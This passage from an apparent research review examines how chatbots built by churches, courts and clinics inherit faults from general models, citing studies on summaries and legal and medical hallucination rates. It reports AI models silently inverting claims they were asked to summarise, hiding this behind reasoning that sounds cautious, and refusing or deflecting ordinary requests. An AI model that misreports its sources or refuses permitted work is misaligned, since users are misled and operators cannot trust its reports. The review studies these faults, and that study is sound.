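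The size of the gap depended heavily on the subject. Zahraei and colleagues also used the documents in other tasks, including one close to a chatbot's work, in which the model had to say in one sentence what the study concluded. The instructions told it to report only what the document said and to add no knowledge of its own. These are the average gaps, in percentage points, for the 19 checkpoints with public weights:

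| Task | Safety and social bias | Facts and mathematics | Contested subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer a question about the study | 30.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Say whether the document supports a claim | 33.0 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

The contested subjects included political ideology, moral judgements about history and open questions in science. Zahraei and colleagues think there was almost no gap on these subjects because the model had no firm belief for the document to contradict. This is encouraging for a church whose corpus takes a side on a disputed moral question. However, a traditional text about the roles of men and women might count as a contested opinion, in which case the gap could be close to zero, or as social bias, in which case it could be around 30 points. The test documents all imitate research reports, so the results don't show which is more likely for a traditional text.

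### How training widens the gap

Larger models had larger gaps. The gap rose from 7.2 points in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to 26.1 in the version with 70 billion, and from 23.2 to 31.4 between the same sizes of Tulu 3. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models have firmer beliefs, detect conflicts more reliably and have had stronger training against passing on unsafe claims.

The gap also grew during post-training. After supervised fine-tuning it was between 4.2 and 12.3 points. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights to favour the preferred answer in each pair, raised the gap from 6.3 to 26.1 points in the smaller Tulu model and from 4.2 to 31.2 in the larger one. A final stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards that a program can check, did not remove it in any family.

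Preference training also made the failures harder to see. The larger Tulu model summarised safety-related documents faithfully 90.9% of the time before DPO and 36.3% afterwards. Silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Other models departed from the source more openly. Claude Sonnet refused to summarise 46.6% of such documents and silently inverted only 1.3%, and Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, added a separate disclaimer to 24.4%.

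To find out how much of this came from safety training, the researchers put a pretrained Llama model through the Tulu post-training process twice, once with the safety examples and once without. Removing them made the model 7.5 points more faithful on safety-related documents after DPO. But the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, partly because the model became slightly less faithful on facts and mathematics. Safety examples therefore contribute to the problem on safety-related subjects but explain little of the total. The gap fell much further, from 21.6 to 10.7 points, when the researchers changed the preference pairs to mark faithful summaries of rejected claims as the preferred answers and repeated the DPO stage.

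Asking a model to reason first often made the problem worse. Llama 3.1 70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet faithfully reported only 10.3% of rejected claims, and its rate for accepted claims fell to 42.4% because it also treated true statements that sounded unlikely as suspect. In its written reasoning on safety-related documents, it nearly always described the source as untrustworthy and gave this as grounds for not reporting the claim. An operator who read the reasoning might mistake it for responsible caution.

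Real documents seem to provoke milder changes. Seven models summarised 328 health-misinformation posts, and when they answered without reasoning first, between 37.2% and 45.7% of each model's summaries were unfaithful. Nearly all the failures were hedges. Only 2 of 4,592 responses, including those written after reasoning, silently inverted a claim. The test had no matching set of true posts, so these figures can't show how much of the unfaithfulness came from disagreement with the claims. The posts also made their claims less forcefully than the artificial research reports did. Official texts are closer in tone to those reports, so the more worrying results from the reports may be the relevant ones for a curated corpus.

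### When a departure is wanted

Zahraei and colleagues distinguish requests for a report, such as "summarize what this document claims", from requests for advice, such as "should I drink bleach?", where they want the model to intervene rather than pass on dangerous instructions. A single question to a specialised assistant is often both. A patient who asks a hospital's chatbot how much of a drug to take wants advice, and the chatbot gives it by reporting the hospital's guideline.

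A misprint in a hospital's guideline might make a dose ten times too high. If the chatbot gives the printed figure and warns that it is far above the usual maximum, the patient can ask a pharmacist and the hospital can correct the page. If the chatbot silently substitutes the usual dose, the patient may be safe, but the misprint stays in the corpus and the answer links to a page with a different number. Silent substitution does more damage when the source is right, or when the user wants to know what the source teaches. For example, a user who reads a summary that reverses a church's teaching will believe that the church holds the opposite view and will have no reason to check.

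Instructions can suppress the open disagreement that would help here. Zahraei and colleagues also tested telling models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. This made GPT-4o 17.5 points more faithful on rejected claims, but it made five of the 15 models less faithful. Gemma 3 12B had often reported safety-related claims accurately and added a separate disclaimer. With disclaimers banned, its faithfulness on those documents fell by 26.3 points. A court that tells its chatbot to answer only from its own pages should probably add that the chatbot may flag a page that looks wrong.

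### Whether biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning

Post-training produced much of the faithfulness gap, but other dispositions seem to depend more on pretraining. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, systematic departures from rational judgement like those psychologists find in people. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls a judgement towards it. A model shows anchoring if it allocates more resources after a question that mentions "more than 74%". For each bias, the researchers compared answers with and without such a cue and converted the difference into a score from −1 to 1.

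They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instruction examples, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings. If the instruction examples determine a model's biases, models fine-tuned on the same set should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining determines them, the similarity should be between models built from the same pretrained model.

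Pretraining mattered more than instruction tuning. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. On average, models from different pretrained bases were 12% further apart than models from the same base, compared with only 4% for models tuned on different instruction sets. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

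A difference of 12% is modest, and pretraining alone did not produce the biases. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the pretrained models scored close to zero, with 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction sets, most of the models kept the direction of bias associated with their pretrained base. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out a bias whose direction pretraining had already influenced. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the pretraining text may not be the only cause, although the results from Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more alike, partly address this concern.

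In an earlier study of social bias, Steed et al. tested the bias transfer hypothesis, the theory that prejudices a model learns in pretraining carry over into the task it performs after fine-tuning. They found that bias in the fine-tuning data mattered more than bias from pretraining in their tasks, and recommended curating that data. However, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reported that reducing bias before fine-tuning could help in tasks such as detecting hate speech and predicting people's occupations from short biographies.

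The results can differ because the studies measured different things. A classifier trained to predict occupations gets thousands of labelled examples of the same judgement that researchers later test. If those labels link nursing with women, the classifier will learn the link whatever the pretrained model contained. General instruction examples contain little about anchoring, so more of that behaviour comes from the pretrained model. The comparisons also differ, since Steed et al. altered the bias of a pretrained model, whereas Itzhak and colleagues compared two different models. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* adds that the earlier weak results came from masked models, which learn to fill in missing words, while current chatbots run on models that predict the next word.

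This suggests that an institution's fine-tuning will mostly change the dispositions its examples cover. A court that trains its chatbot on answers about probate may control the chatbot's tone towards grieving relatives without changing its tendency to favour believable conclusions. A chatbot that works only by retrieval gets no such training, so it keeps the tone and the bias of the vendor's model.

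### Characters who know too much

Some institutions also give a chatbot a character, as the group Catholic Answers did with its animated priest "Father Justin". A character from a particular period or book should know only what that person could have known, but the general model has often learned what happened later. A chatbot playing Dr Watson on the day he meets Sherlock Holmes should seem puzzled by a question about the Reichenbach Falls, where Holmes appears to die years later, but the model beneath it was probably trained on many accounts of the falls.

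*TimeChara* (2024) tests for this kind of leak with about 11,000 questions set at 219 points in time. Some concern events in the character's future, some concern past events, and some are based on things that never happened. For past events, the character should describe those it witnessed but not claim to have been present at the others. The main evaluation used a sample of 600 questions to test four general models, including GPT-4o, playing the characters. It left out models trained to play one character because training one for every point in time was impractical. The benchmark therefore tests whether a general model can, without any change to its weights, withhold knowledge its character lacks.

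An ordinary fact-check would miss this error because what Watson knows about the falls is true, even though he shouldn't know it yet. A legal chatbot could make the same kind of error when explaining an old will under the law of the year it was signed. If it brings in a later reform, its explanation might be accurate under current law but wrong for that will.

### General models on questions of faith

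Most recent tests of AI and religion concern general models without a religious corpus. They measure the defaults that a church's or mosque's chatbot would have to overcome, the most consistent of which is to omit religion. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), a consortium of researchers found that people considered religion relevant to answers about grief and loss 59% of the time, while models mentioned it 16% of the time. On ethical questions, such as whether it is acceptable to lie to a friend, the figures were 45% and 5%. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), models averaged 0.084 on a scale of religious relevance. Most scored close together, but Grok 4.20 was a notable exception.

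Models are also not neutral about religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) asked general models about converting from one religion to another, then reversed the pair. For some pairs, the responses were persistently more positive in one direction than the other. The paper does not call these differences bias, since religions differ in how they receive converts and what they ask of members.

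Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, say that models usually default to "procedural secularism", meaning that they avoid theological commitments, put personal autonomy first and rely on therapeutic or consensus-based language. They scored 20 general models on 807 questions, using both pluralist and Christian criteria. Scores were about 17 points lower under the Christian criteria, and 31 points lower for faith and spirituality. The questions did not ask for a Christian answer, so the drop measures how far a model's usual answer is from a Christian standard. It doesn't show that the model would fail to meet that standard if an operator asked it to.

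Some evidence suggests that asking a model for the Christian view helps. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026*, tested 46 general models for the evangelical network Évangile 21 and found that scores on ethics changed significantly when the question included "according to Christianity". They still describe pluralism as the models' default on elementary questions of theology.

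*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) tested 14 general models on 120 scenarios, with and without pastoral instructions but with no corpus. The instructions told models to support their claims, respect the user's freedom to decide and recommend human help when needed. They raised every model's score, and the average rose from 87.17 to 91.13 out of 100. Answers that treated a core Christian doctrine as optional fell from 54 to 38, out of 2,198 responses in each condition. Only about a fifth of the scenarios concerned core doctrine, so the rate on those questions was probably higher than these totals suggest.

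Chao suggests that the remaining cases may come from post-training that rewards models for avoiding offence, but did not test this. A corpus might help where instructions did not, since the models in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* reported contested claims faithfully when they had a document to summarise. Chao's scores also warrant some caution, because the three language models that assigned them were more generous in 92.3% of comparisons than a panel of theologians from five traditions, all played by GPT-5.4. The disagreement was largest on core doctrine.

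Another of Chao's categories is "tradition-flattening", which includes answering a Catholic's question as if the user were an evangelical, or merging rival views of the Eucharist into a vague consensus. *3 warnings every Christian needs before asking AI spiritual questions* (Youssef, 2026), an article in the Christian press, uses a similar term, "doctrinal flattening", for answers that are accurate but dangerously incomplete, and attributes the term to new research. The summary published with the article doesn't identify the study or the systems it tested, so the term can't count as evidence about general or specialised chatbots.

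### Assistants built on religious texts

Tests of specialised religious assistants are fewer, and they mostly measure correctness. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) is unusual in comparing a general model with specialised versions of it, some trained further and others able to retrieve Islamic texts. Retrieval substantially improved correctness, and the largest improvement came from letting the model search repeatedly. The paper leaves disagreement between schools of Islamic law to future work, so its results give little indication of whether the specialised versions still blend those schools.

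*Ansari* (2026), an account of a specialised Islamic assistant, explains that invented sources are especially harmful in religion because a made-up hadith, or saying attributed to the Prophet Muhammad, gives a false statement religious authority. The paper argues that retrieval prevents this because the model "can cite only what it has retrieved", which limits what the assistant may assert to what is in the corpus, but retrieval alone cannot enforce that limit. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) set out to compare Ansari and another specialised system, Fanar, with plain GPT-4o on 50 Islamic writing prompts. It reports that Ansari itself ran on GPT-4o and Claude, so any caution or vagueness those models have about religion could also reach Ansari's users.

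Bible chatbots seem to fail in the opposite way from general models. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* reports on a study that found their answers regularly presented one interpretation of scripture as definitive and rarely mentioned historical, sacramental or tradition-based readings. This tendency could be inherited, if the general model was trained mostly on one tradition's writing about the Bible. It could equally come from the operator's instructions or choice of texts, and a church that wants its own reading presented as definitive might not consider it an error.

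The origin of an answer can be just as unclear when the corpus is large and official. In April 2024, Magisterium AI, a specialised Catholic assistant, drew on more than 5,700 church documents and 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* reports that the assistant answered "no" when asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, although recent Vatican guidance allowed priests to judge when such a blessing was appropriate. The general model may have learned the older position from web text, the search may have returned older documents, or the corpus may have lacked the new guidance. Catholic News Service does not say which passages the search returned, so we cannot tell which of these caused the answer.

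## Measured error rates of assistants in law and medicine

Researchers in law and medicine have measured how often assistants fail, rather than relying on single wrong answers such as Magisterium AI's about blessings, by asking an assistant dozens or hundreds of questions and checking the answers. These error rates include every kind of error, including those caused by bad searches and gaps in the corpus. Some of the studies also swapped the general model for another, which helps show what share of the errors comes from it.

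### The first audit of commercial legal tools

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial assistants. Lexis+ AI searches LexisNexis's full collection of cases, statutes and commentary. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which appears to run on GPT-4, searches Thomson Reuters's equivalent collection. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only articles about legal practice written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, they gave the same questions to GPT-4 without any documents and told it to cite case law and avoid hedging.

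The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly before the main tests, so they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from practice bar exams, and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a mistake for the assistant to correct, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from a solar panel.

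The researchers graded each answer by hand. An answer was correct if everything in it was true and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question. A false answer counted as a hallucination, and so did a true one whose cited source didn't support it or didn't apply. Refusals and true answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

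| Assistant | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026), a law librarian's review, reports that GPT-4 without documents hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate mostly because it seldom gave a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 46% of its answers were hallucinations, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 21% of Lexis+ AI's. Westlaw's assistant also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination.

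The search and the model can fail together, as they did when Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision that Judge Brinkema wrote and that only one case outside its own history has cited. The answer's next sentence implied that a different judge, Ellis, had written it. Magesh and colleagues think the search matched the first name "Luther" to the plaintiff's surname, and "judge" to a word that appears nine times in the short order. The general model then presented the case as Wilgarten's, although a real court order is very unlikely to name a fictional judge. The model probably had no stored information about his opinions and followed the question's false premise.

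The researchers also looked for causes by comparing each hallucinated answer with the documents the search had returned. One answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
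| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The general model's role is clearest in the reasoning errors. Westlaw's assistant wrote that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in what they created in *Second Life*, an online game. The passage it cited only described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. This looks like a simple misreading, and the model may have had no prior leaning on the point.

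What a model learned in training could affect its answers more where a special rule departs from a general one. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen much more text about the general rule in training, and may follow that training more closely than the retrieved text. They offer this as a reason to expect errors, but did not trace any of the errors they found to it.

In one of the researchers' examples, Ask Practical Law AI was asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. It described the standard as current law and cited three articles, all of which discussed the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn it. The error may have come from the general model, which was trained on many older texts that treat the standard as valid. But the researchers could not see the passages the model was given, and those may have described only the old law.

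A missing citation is weak evidence that a statement came from the general model. In one answer, Westlaw's assistant stated an exception to a rule without citing a source, but the wording came from a Missouri case in its search results. The state's supreme court had overruled that case on that point. The researchers suspect that the product adds citations after writing an answer and leaves out any to overruled cases.

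### The vendors' replies and the newer versions

The audit's first version, in May 2024, omitted Westlaw's assistant because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called the comparison with Lexis+ AI unfair for that reason. In a statement on the library news site infoDOCKET, Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into cases and statutes. The company then granted access to the Westlaw assistant, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

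Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the assistant was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn thought Magesh and colleagues found more errors partly because they included kinds of question that customers rarely or never ask. He may be right, since they chose hard questions on purpose and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But Dahn's reply includes neither the questions nor the graded answers, so nobody outside the company can check the 90%. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn later proposed replacing the word "hallucinations" with "errors" and asked how much harm they do.

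LexisNexis also disputed the rate. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the company's own data suggested a much lower one. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis said it promised "not perfection" but that every linked citation would be free of hallucinations. If that means only that each link leads to a real document, the answer about Judge Wilgarten would meet the promise. The company also said that a new version of Lexis+ AI had already addressed many of the problems in the study.

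Both companies have since changed their products. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, an April 2026 article, advises caution in applying the 2024 results to current versions. It also notes that a US appeals court had just found errors in a brief prepared, apparently after August 2025, with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. The case shows errors still occur, but one brief isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

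Only one of the nine studies in LLRX's list of references tested tools from 2025, and it covered neither Lexis nor Westlaw. In that study, by the testing company Vals AI, three smaller legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and human lawyers scored 69%. A legal database therefore gave little or no advantage in overall accuracy over the open web. In a randomised trial from late 2024, 127 law students did legal tasks with different tools. Those using Vincent AI, which retrieves legal documents, produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. Students using o1-preview, a general model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

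LLRX also describes a test of general models on legal questions about different places. The models hallucinated in 45% of cases about Los Angeles, 55% about London and 61% about Sydney. The general model beneath a small state's court chatbot probably knows local law less well than an overall benchmark score suggests.

### Four models and two searches over the same laws

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) controlled which model each assistant used, which auditors of commercial tools could not do. They analysed eight assistants, each combining one of four general models with one of two kinds of search. Keyword search (BM25) looks for passages that share words with the question, while embedding search (E5) looks for passages with a similar meaning. Each assistant answered 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data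 protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code.

The researchers split each answer into separate claims and checked each one against the evidence. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one unsupported claim, then the percentage with at least one claim the evidence contradicts.

| Search and model | GDPR: unsupported | GDPR: contradicted | Civil code: unsupported | Civil code: contradicted |
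| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 20.8 | 45.8 | 24.4 |
| Keyword, Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 20.8 | 41.1 | 27.9 |
| Keyword, GPT-4 | 30.9 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 20.8 |
| Keyword, GPT-5 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Embedding, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 27.9 |
| Embedding, Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| Embedding, GPT-4 | 20.1 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
| Embedding, GPT-5 | 36.2 | 5.3 | 22.0 | 20.8 |

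By the paper's definitions, every contradicted claim is also unsupported, so the contradiction rate should never exceed the unsupported rate. It does in five of the 16 pairs, and the paper does not explain why. The likely reason is that the two rates come from different checking methods. The method used for contradictions rewrites claims as a subject, a relation and an object, so the two methods may divide the same answer differently and reach different verdicts. The paper treats the gap between the rates as a sign of how many errors are additions rather than contradictions, which seems unsafe when the gap can be negative.

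Comparisons between models that used the same search are more reliable, because the models should have received the same passages. With keyword search over the civil code, the share of answers with an unsupported claim ranged from 8.3% for GPT-5 to 45.8% for Llama. The gap was wider on the 35 questions written from an ordinary citizen's point of view, where the rates were 2.9% for GPT-5, 17.1% for GPT-4, 71.4% for Mixtral and 80.0% for Llama. Citizens' questions may share few words with the code, so keyword search may have returned poor passages. GPT-5 may then have declined to answer more often while the smaller models answered anyway, but the paper doesn't report refusals.

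The search method mattered about as much as the model, and the better model did not always make fewer errors. Switching from keyword to embedding search cut Mixtral's error rate on the civil code from 41.1% to 13.7%. The same switch raised GPT-5's error rate from 8.3% to 22.0%, well above that of the much older Mixtral. On the GDPR, it raised GPT-5's error rate from 20.1% to 36.2% but halved its rate of contradictions. The embedding search may have given GPT-5 less of the information it needed, and GPT-5 may have filled the gaps without contradicting the law.

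GPT-5 made fewer claims per answer with embedding search than with keyword search, so longer answers do not explain the increase. A longer answer is still more likely to contain at least one unsupported claim. With keyword search, GPT-5's answers about the GDPR contained about 18 claims on average, of which 1.5% were unsupported. If these were spread randomly across answers, about 24% of answers (1 − 0.985¹⁸) would contain at least one. The actual share was 20.1%, so the errors cluster slightly. Most affected answers contained only one unsupported claim, but one GPT-5 answer about the civil code contained nine.

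GPT-4 and GPT-5 both made errors in more answers about the GDPR than about Luxembourg's civil code. But their GDPR answers were also longer, and the share of unsupported claims was similar for the two laws. With keyword search, for example, it was 1.5% and 1.2% for GPT-5. These results don't suggest that the models fill more gaps per claim when a law is better known, even though the web they learned from contains far more about the GDPR than about the civil code.

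Das and colleagues repeated the test on 142 new questions from a legal expert and concluded that the main patterns held. Llama was still the weakest model overall, but GPT-5 no longer led. With keyword search, 33.8% of GPT-5's answers about the civil code contained an unsupported claim, compared with 9.9% of GPT-4's. GPT-5 contradicted the evidence less often than GPT-4 in three of the four comparisons and equally often in the fourth. The best model may therefore depend on whether an institution is more concerned about unsupported claims or contradictions.

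The new set also included more questions with false premises. One such question from the original set asks how the GDPR requires companies to file their assessments in a public registry, which the GDPR does not require. With keyword search, 30.8% of GPT-5's answers to the new false-premise questions about the GDPR contained an unsupported claim, compared with 15.6% for general research questions. Magesh and colleagues instead found that the commercial tools did best on false-premise questions. Their grading was more forgiving on these questions, because a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the search had found no relevant sources.

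The rates from Das and colleagues are less certain than hand-graded ones. Experts validated the benchmark's questions and reference answers, but the paper leaves expert review of the hallucination labels to future work. An unsupported claim may also be true, and it could come from the model's memory or a mistaken inference from a passage.

### Cancer questions that the source does not cover

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao's 2025 study, *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, varied both the model and its source of information. It used 62 questions in Japanese, of the kind patients and relatives ask. The website of Japan's National Cancer Center had answers to 31 of them and did not cover the topics of the other 31. The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each with passages from that website, with Google search results, and with no documents. They instructed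 all the chatbots to admit when they did not know.

A hallucination here meant an invented name, a false statement or an unproven claim that could cause medical harm. The table gives the number of questions answered and, in brackets, how many of those answers contained a hallucination.

| Source and model | 31 covered questions | 31 uncovered questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer website, GPT-4 | 22 (0) | 0 |
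| Cancer website, GPT-3.5 | 30 (2) | 0 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 (2) | 16 (6) |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 (3) | 22 (11) |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 31 (12) | 31 (11) |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 31 (15) | 31 (10) |

When the models could draw only on the cancer website, neither answered any question the site didn't cover. That is far better than in the laboratory tests, where models often answered after researchers removed a needed fact. This may be because the website lacked the whole topic, as when a user asked which hospital in part of Sapporo would be best for treating bile duct cancer. A model can probably recognise a missing topic more easily than one missing step in otherwise relevant text, such as a court page that explains the affidavit but omits the waiting period.

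GPT-4 was sometimes too cautious, and also declined nine questions that the website did answer. The researchers suggest that faults in the search or in how they had stored the pages may have caused this.

The model made little difference to the error rate among the answers given. With Google results, 8 of GPT-4's 30 answers (27%) and 14 of GPT-3.5's 50 (28%) contained a hallucination. GPT-3.5 made more errors in total mainly because it answered more questions. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, but the odds of a hallucination were an estimated 9.4 times as high with Google as with the cancer website. That estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 17.5).

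Nishisako and colleagues attribute many of the errors made with Google results to unreliable web pages, but they did not check the pages behind each answer. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both models recommended turkey tail with Google results, and GPT-4 also recommended it without any documents. The Google versions may have repeated a web page or an idea from their training, and the answers alone don't show which. The grading is also somewhat uncertain, because the abstract describes two independent reviewers, while the main text describes one author who reviewed the answers and consulted another in unclear cases. Both models are now several generations old.

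### Two small models with the same guidelines

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. It runs entirely on an Android device because internet access there is unreliable. The assistant searches 87 clinical guidelines and gives the best three passages to Gemma 4 E4B, a small general model from Google. Ren removed this search from the test. The assistant is still a prototype and has not had a field trial.

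To choose the general model, Ren gave several candidates the same 2,989 questions, each with up to three passages that an AI judge had rated as containing a complete or specific answer. A model trained to detect hallucinations flagged suspicious answers, and GPT-5 sorted them. Ren counted an answer as unfaithful if it contradicted the passages or added a clinical claim they did not support. Omissions and refusals did not count.

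| Model and prompt | Contradicted the passages | Added an unsupported claim | Share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 E4B, original prompt | 51 | 28 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, new prompt | 44 | 55 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3n E4B, original prompt | 91 | 96 | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3n E4B, new prompt | 88 | 105 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, original prompt | 16 | 59 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, new prompt | 21 | 90 | 3.7% |

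With the original prompt, Gemma 3n contradicted its passages almost twice as often as Gemma 4, although the two models are about the same size and come from the same company. Gemma 4 was about as faithful to its passages as Qwen, which has roughly 100 times as many weights. A model's size therefore doesn't reliably predict how closely it will follow approved texts.

Ren wrote the new prompt because Gemma 4 kept telling nurses to see a doctor. The prompt addressed the user as a clinician and required specific first steps before any advice to refer the patient. On 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses, the share of evasive answers fell from 32.7% to 3.2%, and the share of key facts covered rose from 14% to 28%. The prompt made the model more useful partly by encouraging it to add information that the supplied passages did not contain. In the test with those passages, refusals among the flagged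 answers fell from 27 to 7, while unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. Contradictions did not increase.

The low rates in the table probably miss some errors. Ren had GPT-5 recheck 50 unflagged answers for each model and prompt, then extrapolated to all the answers. With the original prompt, the estimated rate of unfaithful answers rose to 19% for Gemma 4 and 27% for Gemma 3n. With a third, more structured prompt, Qwen had the lowest rate in the full count, 0.97%, but the highest estimate, 96%. Ren rejects the higher figures because they count long answers as unfaithful for including sound clinical advice that isn't in three short passages. But for an assistant that must answer only from approved texts, sound advice from the model's memory is still gap-filling. Some of the advice may appear elsewhere in the guidelines, so it is hard to tell where the true rate lies between the two figures.

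Adding the guidelines did not improve the complete assistant's answers on average. With the new prompt, Gemma 4 covered 32.8% of the key facts in the Kenyan cases without the guidelines and 27.9% with them. Under the original prompt, a better search raised the share of relevant passages from 27.0% to 39.6%, but coverage of key facts stayed at about 12.5%. A fact counts towards coverage whether it came from the guidelines or from memory, so a model that answers freely from memory can outscore one that keeps to the passages. An institution that used such a score to tune its assistant might encourage it to fill gaps from memory.

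The search results could still determine an individual answer. When a question described a pregnant patient with "severe nausea", the search found a page on treatment and Gemma 4 named specific drugs. When the question instead used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the search returned a definition and a student exercise, and the answer mentioned only "an antiemetic". Gemma 4 did not add drug names from memory, so this answer was faithful to the retrieved text but not very useful.

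Gemma 3n was more willing to give specific answers, but more of its answers were dangerous. An AI judge rated 4 of its answers to the Kenyan cases as dangerous with the original prompt and 11 with the new one. One of these answers recommended the antibiotic ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, in whom it can cause brain damage. Gemma 4 gave no answers rated dangerous with the original prompt and one with the new prompt, though a second AI model judged that rating to be a false alarm. AI models made all of these assessments, and Ren acknowledges lacking the clinical training to confirm them.

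### The general model's share of the errors

The legal benchmark gives a rough estimate of how many bad answers a different general model would have avoided. With keyword search over the civil code, 45.8% of Llama's answers contained an unsupported claim, against 8.3% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 therefore avoided the problem on at least 82% of the questions where Llama made an unsupported claim. Comparing Llama with the best model in each of the other three settings gives minimums of 32%, 58% and 70%.

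These percentages measure how much the results depend on the choice of model, which includes more than inherited errors. Llama may have filled gaps from memory, or it may have been worse at reading French legal text. GPT-5's remaining errors also cannot all be attributed to the corpus and the search, because general models often make the same mistakes as one another.

For the commercial legal tools, the closest available measure of errors from the underlying model is the share of hallucinations that involved reasoning errors. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, or about 20% of all its answers, and to 28% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, or about 5% of all its answers. This category includes simple misreading as well as any reliance on the model's memory. Some errors in other categories may also involve the model, for instance when it received the right passage and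 did not use it.

MAM-AI's test with supplied passages comes closest to isolating the general model, because it ruled out search failures. Ren traced 16 of the unfaithful answers to contradictions within the guidelines, and the rest came from the model. But a model can contradict a guideline's dose either because it learned a different dose in training or because it misread the passage. Asking for the dose again without the guideline would help distinguish these causes.

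When the cancer study tested the models without documents, GPT-4 hallucinated on 12 of the 31 covered questions and GPT-3.5 on 15. With the cancer website's pages, the two models gave 52 answers, of which 2 contained a hallucination, although GPT-4 avoided some risk by declining nine questions. Even if both errors came from memory, inherited errors would make up less than 4% of the answers. That share is close to the rate at which Claude Opus and GPT-4o kept a wrong prior in *ClashEval*, but two errors are too few to give the match much weight.

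A similar comparison may be possible for Westlaw. Its assistant appears to run on GPT-4, and Magesh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 202 questions without documents. If the two often gave the same wrong answer to the same question, Westlaw's assistant probably inherited many of its errors from GPT-4. The overall error rates, 33% for Westlaw and 43% for GPT-4, can't show this because they may have failed on different questions.

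## Reported failures of chatbots built by courts, churches and cities

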